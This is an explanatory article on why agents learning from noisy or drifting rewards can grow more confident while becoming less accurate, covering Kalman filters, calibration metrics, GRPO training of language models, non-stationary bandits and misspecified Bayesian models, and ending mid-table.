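# The gap between confidence and accuracy in agents that learn from noisy or changing rewards

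## What do confidence, accuracy and calibration mean for an agent that learns from rewards?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards instead of worked examples. The system, or agent, chooses an action, receives a reward and changes its behaviour to get more reward in future. Its policy, usually a set of probabilities, is the rule it uses to choose actions. For example, a program can learn from clicks which headlines to display, and a language model can learn by receiving a point for each mathematics problem it solves.

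An agent that learns from rewards has some confidence, stated or implicit, which is the probability it gives to being right. Accuracy is how often it is right or, when it estimates a quantity, how close the estimate is to the true value. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. About 70% of the claims that a well-calibrated agent makes with 70% confidence are true. An agent is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy. Experience should raise both confidence and accuracy, and often does, but learning from rewards does not guarantee this. Rewards can be noisy, the thing that earns a reward can change, and some agents help produce their own rewards. Under any of these conditions, an agent may become more confident while becoming less accurate.

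### The learning loop, noise and drift

The simplest agents of this sort are bandit learners, which take their name from slot machines. A bandit learner faces a few options of unknown value, picks one at a time and sees only the reward of the option it picked. Someone who chooses a café for lunch every day is in much the same position. Going to a café is the action, the quality of the lunch (say, out of ten) is the reward, and the update is a revision of what the diner expects from that café next time:

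new estimate = old estimate + K × (reward − old estimate)

The term in brackets is the prediction error. K is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much one lunch changes the estimate. If the diner expected a 6, got an 8 and K is 0.25, the new estimate is 6.5.

How large K should be depends on why lunches surprise the diner. If the cook is as good as ever and the soup is just saltier on some days, the cause is noise, which is variation in the reward around a fixed underlying value. If the cook has retired and the food is now worse, the cause is drift, which is a change in the underlying value itself. Drift can be gradual or sudden, and rewards that drift are called non-stationary. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation*, call noise "stochasticity" and drift "volatility", and stress that they require opposite responses. K should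 be small when noise is heavy, because a single lunch is weak evidence, and large when drift is heavy, because the old lunches are out of date.

Noise and drift both make rewards surprising, but they differ in how they affect the order of rewards over time. Drift makes consecutive rewards resemble each other, while noise weakens the resemblance. A learner that cannot detect one of them will therefore tend to mistake it for the other.

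Piray (2026), in *Not all uncertainty is alike*, writes the loop out for a bandit with both ingredients, using the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy readings. The agent's belief about an option is a bell curve with a mean (the estimate) and a variance P. With v for the variance that drift adds at each step and s for the variance of the noise, the two remaining formulas are:

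K = (P + v) / (P + v + s)

new P = (1 − K) × (P + v)

Suppose P is 4 and s is 12. Without drift, K is 4/16 = 0.25 and P falls to 3, so the diner becomes more confident. With v = 4, K is 8/20 = 0.4 and P rises to 4.8, because drift adds more uncertainty than one lunch removes. For a café the diner does not visit, the estimate doesn't change and P grows by v each day.

The formula for P does not include the reward. In the driftless case, the variance falls to 3 whether the lunch was the expected 6 or a 1. So this agent's certainty depends on how many observations it has made and on the values of v and s that it assumes, not on whether its predictions came true. If the assumed values are wrong, its confidence is wrong too. An agent could infer v and s from the rewards as it receives them, as a model built by Piray and Daw does, but it then has to tell noise from drift.

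Noise and drift both make an agent less certain of an option's value. But Piray proves that the value of trying an option to gain information never falls as drift increases and never rises as noise increases. A single measure of uncertainty is therefore limited, because two agents can be equally unsure of an option while only one of them has much to gain from trying it again.

### Reading out an agent's confidence

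For a bandit learner with a bell curve, the width of the curve is the natural measure of confidence, and a narrower curve means more confidence. Most neural networks don't keep such a curve, so a common substitute is an ensemble, which is several copies of the network that start from different random settings or see different samples of the data. The ensemble counts as confident if all the copies value an action at about 10, but not if their values range from 2 to 18. This measures whether the copies agree, and copies that learned from the same misleading rewards can agree on the same mistake.

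Another readout is the probability that the policy gives to the action it chose. Strictly, this measures how often the agent takes an action, not how often the action is right, so a policy that goes left 95% of the time looks sure of left even if left is often wrong. The probability is harder still to interpret for language models, which write in tokens (words or pieces of words) that each have their own probability, because these have to be combined. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes the common choice of multiplying them. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean instead, so that length does not matter. For an answer of 100 tokens at 0.99 each, multiplication gives 0.37 and the geometric mean gives 0.99. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) raises the more basic objection that these probabilities reflect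 how likely the text is, so a correct answer with two equally natural wordings has to split its probability between them.

Researchers can avoid the wording problem by asking the model the same question many times and counting how many answers agree. If eight of ten agree, the confidence is 0.8, but this takes ten times as much compute as asking once. A simpler method is to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, which is called verbalized confidence.

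Policy entropy is related to confidence, but it measures how spread out a policy's choices are rather than the probability of being right. For one token it is the sum of −p × log p over all candidate tokens, and for a whole policy it is the average over tokens and answers. With natural logarithms, a choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 if each has a probability of 50%, and 0.06 if the probabilities are 99% and 1%. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) treats low entropy as high confidence. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, by which time it had largely stopped exploring alternatives. The formula does not take correctness into account, so a policy can reach near-zero entropy on a wrong answer as easily as on a right one. *Revisiting Entropy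 in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds an association between more severe entropy collapse and worse calibration, but entropy cannot replace a comparison with correct answers.

Different measures of an agent's confidence can disagree, even about the same answer. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time when simply asked to state their confidence as a percentage, whether their answer is right or wrong. The entropy of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better.

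Kim and Kang ran a better-controlled test on five open models and four question-answering datasets. They kept each answer and its correctness fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probabilities. After a bare question, the average token score was 0.149. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a guess and a probability, it was 0.732. The first score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and the second was above accuracy in all 20. The same answers can therefore make a model look underconfident or overconfident, depending on the text that precedes them.

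Stated percentages were not much better. On one dataset, rewriting a correct answer in its standard form raised the model's stated confidence by 0.114. Across all settings, stated confidence was only 0.056 higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong one. These results suggest that a claim that the model's confidence rose is incomplete unless it specifies the readout and the prompt, and that comparisons across training have to hold both fixed.

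### Scoring confidence against the truth

Suppose an agent gives ten answers. It is 90% confident in each of five answers, four of which are right, and 60% confident in each of the other five, two of which are right. Its accuracy is 0.60 and its average confidence is 0.75. Three measures are commonly used to evaluate a record like this.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the distance between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the distances, with larger groups counting for more:

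ECE = 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better:

Brier = (4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.225

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. In 12 of them the right answer has the higher confidence, and 10 are ties:

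AUROC = (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71

A value of 0.5 means that the confidence does not separate right from wrong at all, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

An agent can improve on one of these measures while getting worse on others. If the same agent had attached 60% to every answer, its ECE would drop to zero, a perfect score, since it is right 60% of the time. But its AUROC would drop to 0.5, its Brier score would worsen from 0.225 to 0.240, and its confidence would no longer help anyone decide which answers to trust. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a similar case in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, a model rewarded for calibration reached an ECE of 2.3%, which they call deceptively low. Its stated confidence clustered around its accuracy of 83%, and its AUROC was only 0.59.

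ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence either, since both raise it equally. Ma and colleagues therefore also report positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the groups in which confidence exceeds accuracy.

Accuracy alone does not measure calibration. When a forecast counts as right if its probability falls on the correct side of 50%, forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained a toy forecaster with two versions of one algorithm. Both versions were 75% accurate, but one had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.239 and the other 0.002.

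### How a language model learns from a verifier

The algorithm in that experiment was a form of GRPO, which is now widely used to train language models to reason. It is used within reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a method that *Tulu 3* (2024) named. In an older approach, a neural network trained to imitate human preferences judged each answer. RLVR replaces that network with an automatic check, called the verifier, which gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing for any other. For mathematics the verifier may compare final answers, and for code it may run tests. The training reward is the one the verifier gives, and the true reward is the one a perfect verifier would have given, so the two differ whenever the verifier makes a mistake.

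The loop is the same as the diner's, on a larger scale. The prompt sets the situation, the model's probabilities over tokens are the policy, and writing a token is an action. GRPO credits every token of an answer equally, so we can treat the whole answer as a single action and the whole problem as a bandit, as Bereket and Leskovec note.

GRPO stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. One update on one question goes as follows. The model answers the question several times, commonly eight. The verifier gives each answer a reward r, usually 1 or 0. The algorithm then works out how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group, a quantity called the advantage:

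A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the rewards in the group. Finally, the training step raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative advantage, with a limit on how much one step can change. If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Bereket and Leskovec traced the difference between their two forecasters to this division by the standard deviation.

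If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls such a group silent. It proves that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation of the group's rewards sets the size of the update, so an evenly split group produces the largest update and a unanimous group produces none. For a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, the paper estimates that 44% of groups of eight are silent. If the model gets a question right 5% of the time, the chance that all eight attempts fail is 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

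When a model gives the same wrong answer in all eight attempts at a question, its confidence, measured by agreement, is at its maximum, but the verifier's rewards can't correct its answer to that question in that training step. The rewards also don't measure confidence, since a lucky guess receives the same reward as a well-founded answer.

### Three changes that are easy to confuse

When confidence and accuracy both change during training, people can easily mistake one pattern for another. The table gives an invented example of each pattern. In each example, the agent gives all its answers the same confidence c and is right with frequency p, so ECE is |c − p| and the Brier score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

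| Change | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence rises, accuracy falls | 0.70 → 0.95 | 0.68 → 0.55 | 0.02 → 0.40 | 0.218 → 0.408 |
| Both rise, confidence faster | 0.60 → 0.90 | 0.55 → 0.70 | 0.05 → 0.20 | 0.250 → 0.250 |
| Both fall, confidence further | 0.90 → 0.50 | 0.70 → 0.50 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 0.250 → 0.250 |

The main subject here is growing overconfidence, whether accuracy falls or only lags behind. "Rising calibration" would be the wrong term for it, because calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy, and in the first two rows confidence rises while that match gets worse. Calibration improves in the last row, but only because the agent's confidence has fallen to match its lower accuracy. Someone who looked only at ECE would conclude that the agent had improved, even though it had lost 20 points of accuracy. The Brier score would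 also miss the loss, because in this example the gain in calibration exactly cancels it.

In a real training run, Ma and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model, on mathematics problems, then tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Accuracy improved, while the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

Wang and colleagues started from the same model and used its stated percentages, but their results are more mixed. On eight mathematics benchmarks, RLVR raised accuracy from 59.3% to 64.2% and ECE fell slightly, from 34.4% to 31.5%, which still leaves a very wide gap between confidence and accuracy. On eight general reasoning benchmarks, which the training had not covered, average accuracy fell from 45.4% to 43.9% and ECE rose from 46.9% to 51.5%. That looks like the first row of the table, but average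 accuracy would have risen without one benchmark, LiveBenchReasoning, where accuracy fell from 52.9% to 29.3%.

Accuracy plus ECE is an upper limit on average stated confidence, and a fair estimate of it when nearly all the calibration error is overconfidence, as seems to be the case here. On LiveBenchReasoning, the sum is about 93% before training and 94% after, so confidence hardly changed and the gap grew because accuracy fell. On PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, the sum rises from about 85% to 93% while accuracy rises only from 20.9% to 21.4%. This closely matches the second row of the table.

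In the same experiments, calibration improved while accuracy fell slightly. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples that paired its own answers with more realistic confidence percentages. On the mathematics benchmarks, accuracy fell from 59.3% to 58.5% and ECE from 34.4% to 14.2%. AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.80, so the model gave lower percentages more often to wrong answers rather than lowering its confidence equally in every answer.

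## Why does an agent that ignores change grow surer as its estimate goes stale?

An agent that assumes fixed rewards treats each reward as another measurement of the same quantity, so it believes its error shrinks every round. If the quantity is drifting, the old measurements describe a value that no longer holds, but the agent still counts them as evidence. Its confidence can therefore keep growing while its estimate becomes less accurate.

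Suppose the rewards from one option have noise with a variance of 1, and the option's true mean takes a random step with a variance of 0.01 each round. A typical step is then 0.1, a tenth of the size of the noise and too small to detect from a single reward. The agent estimates the current mean by averaging all n rewards it has received. If the mean were fixed, the variance of the error would be 1/n, so the agent, which assumes the mean is fixed, calculates its standard error (the typical size of its error) as 1/√n.

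The real error has a second part. The newest reward reflects the latest step in the mean, but the other n − 1 rewards came before it. The n − 2 oldest rewards also miss the step before that, and so on back to the first step, which only the very first reward misses. When k of the n rewards miss a step, the average is off by k/n of that step. Adding up the variances gives

real error variance = 1/n + 0.01 × [1² + 2² + … + (n − 1)²] / n²

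= 1/n + 0.01 × (n − 1)(2n − 1) / (6n)

| Rewards averaged (n) | Believed standard error | Real standard error | How often the agent's "95%" range contains the true mean | Standard error of a filter that expects the drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 92% | 0.36 |
| 17 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 85% | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 26% | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 1.82 | 3% | 0.31 |

The real error is smallest near n = 17. After that, each new reward reduces the error from noise by less than drift increases the error, while the believed error keeps falling. Beyond about 300 rounds, the real error exceeds 1, so the agent would do better to estimate from the latest reward alone.

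### How sure a drift-aware agent can be

The last column of the table shows the Kalman filter, whose learning rate K depends on its current variance P, the drift variance v and the noise variance s. The averaging agent is a Kalman filter that assumes v = 0. Its K is 1/n, so the thousandth reward moves its estimate by only a thousandth of the prediction error.

With the correct value, v = 0.01, P stops falling once each round's drift adds as much uncertainty as the reward removes. To find that point, write M for P + v, the variance just before a reward arrives. The reward reduces M to Ms/(M + s), and the next step of drift adds v again. At the steady state these cancel out:

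M = Ms/(M + s) + v, which simplifies to M² − vM − vs = 0

With v = 0.01 and s = 1, the positive solution is M = 0.105. The learning rate settles at K = 0.105/1.105 = 0.095. P settles at the same value, which gives a standard error of 0.31 that more rewards can't reduce. At this learning rate, a reward from ten rounds ago has 37% of the weight of the newest one, and a reward from a hundred rounds ago has almost none.

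This filter's confidence is correct as long as the drift is of the kind it assumes, but it can be overconfident just after a sudden change. Suppose a café serves lunches worth 6 on average for 100 days, and then a new cook brings them down to 3. Ten lunches later, the averaging diner expects about 5.7, while the filter's estimate is about 4.1. The filter has adapted much faster, but its calculated standard error is still 0.31 when its estimate is off by 1.1, because the formula for P does not include the rewards.

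### Taking drift for noise, and noise for drift

Noise and drift have opposite effects on the steady-state learning rate, K. In the example, quadrupling the noise variance roughly halves K, from 0.095 to 0.049, while quadrupling the drift variance nearly doubles it, to 0.181. Both changes make surprises larger, so an agent that mistakes one for the other will move its learning rate in the wrong direction.

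Estimating the noise from its data hardly helps the averaging agent. After 1,000 rounds, drift has raised the variance of the rewards around their own average from 1 to about 2.7. An agent with no concept of drift treats all of that variance as noise, so it raises its believed standard error only from 0.03 to 0.05, when the real one is 1.82.

Piray and Daw built a model that infers both drift and noise. It keeps many candidate pairs of the two, runs a Kalman filter for each pair, and gives more weight to the pairs that predict the rewards better. In simulations with high or low drift and high or low noise, the model estimated both well and adjusted its learning rate correctly.

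Disabling either the noise estimate or the drift estimate, by fixing it at a small constant, reversed the model's response to that factor. Without the noise estimate, the model treated noise as drift and learned faster as noise increased. Without the drift estimate, it treated drift as noise and learned more slowly as drift increased. The second fault is more dangerous because the model relies most on old rewards when they are least relevant.

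Some animal experiments fit this account. Animals notice fairly quickly that food has stopped following a signal if it used to follow every time, but they take longer if it followed only some of the time. In Piray and Daw's model, the irregular rewards raise the noise estimate, which lowers the learning rate and makes a later change harder to notice. In another experiment, a change in what a signal predicted sped up learning in healthy rats but slowed it in rats with damage to the amygdala, a brain region involved in learning from rewards and threats. The model reproduces this reversal if the damage disables the drift estimate. Because the model was fitted to known results, the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

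### How people handle the two

Pulcu and Browning (2025) tested people directly in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* and found the opposite mistake. Seventy participants chose repeatedly between two shapes that brought wins and losses of up to £1. In blocks with high drift, the average outcome jumped between a low range and a high range every 9 to 15 trials. In blocks with high noise, outcomes scattered around their average with a standard deviation of 35 pence instead of 5. High drift and high noise produced outcomes of similar size, so participants could tell them apart only by the order of the outcomes.

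Participants learned faster when drift was high, as they should have. Noise had no overall effect on their learning rates, but when the average was stable, more noise made them learn faster (p = 0.031), which is the wrong response. An ideal Bayesian observer given the same outcomes adjusted correctly to both drift and noise.

Pulcu and Browning then made the observer's estimates of drift and noise coarser until its choices resembled those of each participant. The coarsened observer tended to label noisy trials as drifting ones. The resemblance proves little, because they had fitted the coarseness to the participants' choices. But the coarsened observer's noise estimate also explained some variation in pupil size that the ideal observer's did not (p = 0.04). Earlier studies had found that people do learn more slowly under noise, but the experimenters had displayed the noise level on the screen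 or made the noise very small compared with the jumps. People seem able to respond to noise when they can recognise it.

A learner that mistakes noise for drift has jumpy estimates, not stale ones, but noise can also raise confidence in another way. In *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence*, Zylberberg, Fetsch and Shadlen (2016) asked people and monkeys to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, and made the motion more erratic without changing its average. Their subjects decided faster and with more confidence, while accuracy fell slightly. They tested the explanation that the brain adds up evidence until the total reaches a threshold. Erratic evidence moves the total away from zero sooner, and a fast-growing total normally indicates strong evidence. A confidence rule that fits ordinary noise therefore gives too much confidence when the noise increases.

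People's choices can also make them seem surer than they report being. In *Confidence Freeze* (2026), people who had an unusually high rate of early success switched after an average of 3.2 losses at the first reversal, compared with 1.8 for the others. In 38% of the high-success group and 12% of the other, stated confidence fell by two or more points while the person repeated the failing choice.

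### Algorithms that forget

An agent that chooses among several options also stops trying the alternatives as it grows more certain. In Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method, the agent draws one random value from its belief about each option every round and picks the option with the highest draw. Uncertain options therefore get an occasional trial, but those trials gradually stop as the beliefs narrow.

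Under the same noise and drift as in the example, an agent might try option B 20 times, estimate its mean reward at 5, and then spend 500 rounds on option A, which it now estimates at 6. If the agent assumes that mean rewards are fixed, its chance of trying B in the next round is less than 1 in 100,000. If it allows for drift, the chance is about one in three, which is also the probability that B is now the better option. An agent that assumes fixed rewards will therefore almost never collect the evidence that could correct its estimate, and it can keep a false belief this way even without drift.

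In a simulation with drifting success rates, *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) shows that the ordinary version, which assumes constant rates, performs worse as the rates drift, while a version that allows for drift continues to perform reasonably well. Theory developed more slowly, and Raj and Kalyani (2017) noted in *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* that very few results existed for Thompson sampling under changing rewards. Later analyses include *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2023) and *Sliding-Window Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Settings* (2024). They cover the two main ways to forget old rewards, which are to give them less weight or to use only the most recent ones.

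Discounting multiplies the weight of every past reward by a number γ, slightly below 1, each round. This caps the agent's effective count of observations at 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.905 the cap is about 10.5, so an agent that takes 1/√count as its standard error never puts it below 0.31, the same floor as the Kalman filter's. When the agent leaves an option alone, that option's discounted count shrinks, so the agent's uncertainty about it grows again and the agent eventually retries it. If nothing is drifting, the discounted average's actual error stays at about 0.22 however many rewards the agent receives, whereas the plain average's would fall to 0.03 after 1,000 rewards.

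A sliding window keeps only the W most recent rewards. In the example the best W is about 17, but an agent has to know the drift and the noise to work that out. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, give a formula based on a drift budget B, the total over all rounds of the largest change in any option's mean. For A options and T rounds,

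W = A^(1/3) × (T/B)^(2/3)

With two options (A), 10,000 rounds (T) and a drift budget (B) of 10, the window is about 126 rounds. Eight times as much drift cuts it to about 31. The resulting regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best option at the time, grows no faster than B^(1/3) A^(1/3) T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. Up to such factors, no algorithm can guarantee better. If the world keeps drifting at the same pace, B grows in proportion to T and so does the bound, so even an agent that forgets old rewards may go on losing a constant amount per round.

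When actions also change the agent's situation, estimating from a window of recent data can itself create a confident error. Cheung and colleagues construct a case that amounts to two rooms joined by two doors. At any time one door works and the other leads back into the same room, and the doors swap roles every so often. If the agent happens to try each door mostly while it isn't working, a record that pools attempts from before and after a swap will show many failures for both. After enough attempts, the agent becomes confident that the other room is almost out of reach, although one door always worked.

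Their remedy is to make the confidence bounds wider than the counts justify, so that the agent keeps considering the possibility that a door works, whereas the usual advice in the field is to make the bounds as tight as the data allow. The agent explores more as a result, and the guaranteed regret grows with T^(3/4) instead of T^(2/3). The width also has to suit the drift. When B is unknown, they add a second learner that tries different windows and widths and favours those that earn more.

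Change detection is meant to avoid constant forgetting by widening the bounds only after a change. *Q-Learning with Shift-Aware Upper Confidence Bound in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Parker and colleagues, 2026) modifies a method that adds an exploration bonus to the estimated value of each action. In the original method, the bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of visits whether or not the world has changed, so after a shift the agent keeps exploiting its old policy. The modified method divides the bonus by p, the likelihood of the latest outcome under a model of recent experience. After 400 visits, a fall in p from 1 to 0.1 makes the bonus as large as it would be after four visits.

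This method had lower regret than the original on two grid-navigation tasks, and a neural-network version did better than comparable methods on a pole-balancing task and a hospital-allocation task. A larger bonus does not address other difficulties that neural networks can have after a change. The method's detector models where actions lead, so it would miss a change in the rewards alone. Any detector also needs time to tell a change from bad luck. With a noise variance of 1, a fall of 0.5 in the mean equals two standard errors only after about 16 rewards.

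### Language-model agents when the rewards change

A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it plays a bandit task, so it adapts only by reading the record of its earlier choices and rewards. It has no explicit v or s, but researchers can compare its behaviour with that of learners that have them. The results depend strongly on the task.

Language models can adapt quickly when an error is clear evidence of a change. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used a card-sorting task in which the sorting rule changes without notice and each match is marked "correct" or "incorrect". Models fitted to the choices suggest that the language models typically responded more strongly than people to both kinds of feedback. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) reports a reversal task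 in which accuracy dropped to nearly zero at the switch. In sessions where language models and people had grasped the task's structure, accuracy recovered after a single error to about 80% for the language models and above 90% for people. In the other sessions, both relearned gradually.

Results differ when rewards are noisy. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave three models 250 choices between two options. The better option won 80% of the time and the worse one 20%, though at times both won half the time. The state (which of these odds applied) changed once the model had mostly chosen the target option, or after 16 trials at the latest. The results below come from the version in which the next state was random, and from human data used as a reference.

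| Agent | Switched after a loss | Trials spent on the old best option after a change | Expected coins lost in the 20 trials after a change | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 27.4 | 460 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 21% | 10.1 | 317 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 10.9 | 369 | 131 |
| Humans | 50% | 2.9 | 354 | 137 |

All three models repeated a winning choice more than 93% of the time, but reacted to losses much less than people did. DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed with an old choice for longer than any one state could last, so its streaks ran through several changes. Wang, Ward and Zhang also fitted simple learning models to the choices, which gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a learning rate for losses of about 0.03, compared with 0.76 for people. Gemini-3-Flash's learning rates for wins and losses were nearly equal, at about 0.25, but its choices were far more deterministic than people's. With the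 fitted values, if one option's estimated value were 0.5 higher than the other's, Gemini would choose it about 99% of the time, and a person about 66%.

Switching less after a loss is not always a mistake, because the better option also loses one time in five. Gemini-3-Flash nearly matched the human total and lost fewer coins after changes. The count of trials on the old option also overstates rigidity in this version of the task. After a tied spell, the old best option is the best again in about a quarter of cases, and the measure then counts correct choices as persistence. Still, DeepSeek's low total shows that its persistence lowered its score. The models had to reply with a single letter, so the experiment does not show how they would choose if they could reason first.

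Agents can choose rigidly even when rewards don't drift. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), reward probabilities were fixed, and DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after about 3% of losses or fewer at the least random settings. The problem appeared earlier in *Reflection-Bench* (2024), where all five models with scores below 50 failed to adapt when the reward probabilities reversed after trial 20, although most of the others tended to switch after a loss.

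Agents that use tools face a more practical version of the problem. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents three groups of interchangeable scheduling tools, only one of which worked reliably, and changed the reliable group without notice during a 90-turn session. When the first change in the test branch made the reliable group one that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 still completed 87% of turns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 66% and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite 39%. GPT-5.5 succeeded mainly by calling several groups at once, which was inefficient but effective. The weaker agents more often settled into a routine that left out the working tools.

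Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had succeeded most recently and to switch groups after a failure. The test's main score is the product of the shares of calls that went to the reliable group after each change, so both hedging and failure lower it. With the instruction, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.38 to 0.74 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It rose much less for MiMo-V2.5, from 0.13 to 0.15, and for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, from 0.25 to 0.32. The two stronger agents seem able to follow evidence of a change, but did not do so consistently without the instruction.

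These experiments can't show how sure a model should have been that something had changed. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, solved this problem by training small language models from scratch on puzzle games whose probabilities they had set. In a typical game, a key opens a chest four times in five. In 5% of games, the lock has changed, so the key never works and the agent needs a hammer. By Bayes' rule, one failure of the key raises the probability of a changed lock from 5% to 21%, and a second failure raises it to 57%. Switching to the hammer is the better choice once the probability passes about 44%.

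Before reward training, the models matched these beliefs closely, giving the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two. Training with a form of GRPO changed these probabilities to 10% and 77%. The choices improved because the reward depends on picking the better tool, not on reporting a belief. But if we read the policy's probabilities as confidence, the agent is now 77% sure after two failures of a change that the evidence makes 57% likely.

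The outcome was worse when the models had rarely seen the switch before reward training. When the switch appeared in at most 1 of every 232 decisions made after two failures in the original games, none of 90 training runs learned it. Training removed between a quarter and a half of the small probability the models had given the hammer, because the key usually worked and earned rewards. The models could learn the switch from a group of attempts only if at least one attempt switched and won, and a run needed about 35 such groups for an even chance of learning it. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs in the 1-in-232 case learned the switch, so the agents could adapt but had previously had too few successful examples.

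Larger agents in richer settings still have trouble with change. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) tested agents in environments with hidden, drifting rules and found that they remained limited in both exploring and revising their hypotheses. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh and Shrivastava (2026) altered command-line tasks so that a strategy that had worked would now fail, while the goal stayed the same and achievable. The agents often came across evidence of the change but failed to work out its cause and revise their strategy. Further training on altered tasks improved performance on both new alterations and the original tasks.

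## How can more data make an agent certain of something false?

The averaging agent became more certain of a stale estimate because it had ruled out drift in advance. An agent can wrongly rule out many other possibilities. Its model is misspecified if the truth is not among the hypotheses it considers, and this can make it certain of something false even when the rewards never change.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and an agent considers only two hypotheses: the chance of heads is 50%, or it is 80%. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating beliefs on evidence, divides all the probability between these two, so the agent can never conclude that both are wrong. We can track the agent's belief by its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the first hypothesis's probability divided by the second's. Log-odds of 0 mean the agent is undecided, and log-odds of 7 mean it is 99.9% sure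 the chance is 50%.

Each toss adds to the log-odds the logarithm of its probability under the first hypothesis (50% heads) divided by its probability under the second (80% heads). A head adds log(0.5/0.8) = −0.47 and a tail adds log(0.5/0.2) = +0.92. Since 60% of tosses are heads, the average toss adds 0.085. After 1,000 tosses the log-odds are around 85, and the agent is practically certain that the coin is fair, although the tosses are only evidence that 50% is closer to the truth than 80%.

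Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the general result that belief ends up confined to the hypotheses closest to the truth. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of an outcome's true probability divided by its probability under the hypothesis. For the coin, the divergence is 0.020 for the 50% hypothesis and 0.105 for the 80% one, and the difference is the 0.085 that each toss adds on average. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to sets of hypotheses too flexible to describe with a finite number of parameters.

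Berk also showed that belief may never settle if several hypotheses are equally close to the truth. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, a 40% and a 60% chance of heads. The log-odds between them follow a random walk. After 10,000 tosses, there is about a 91% chance that the agent is more than 99% sure of one of the two, and later tosses can still change its mind.

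### When the agent's choices decide what it sees

Unlike the coin's observer, a bandit learner influences its data by choosing which arms (options) to play, so which hypothesis fits best can depend on its choices. With a finite list of models, a Thompson-sampling agent draws one whole model from its beliefs each round, instead of a separate value for each arm, and plays the best arm under that model. This works well when the agent's prior, its belief before any data, is correct. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (2026) proves that the method then picks a worse arm at most twice as often, on average, as any other policy.

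The outcome can be very different when the agent's models are misspecified. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyses this case for two arms and two models. Here is an example with a noise variance of 1.

| Arm | Average reward under model V | Average reward under model G | True average reward | Average change in the log-odds for V per pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
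| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.40 |

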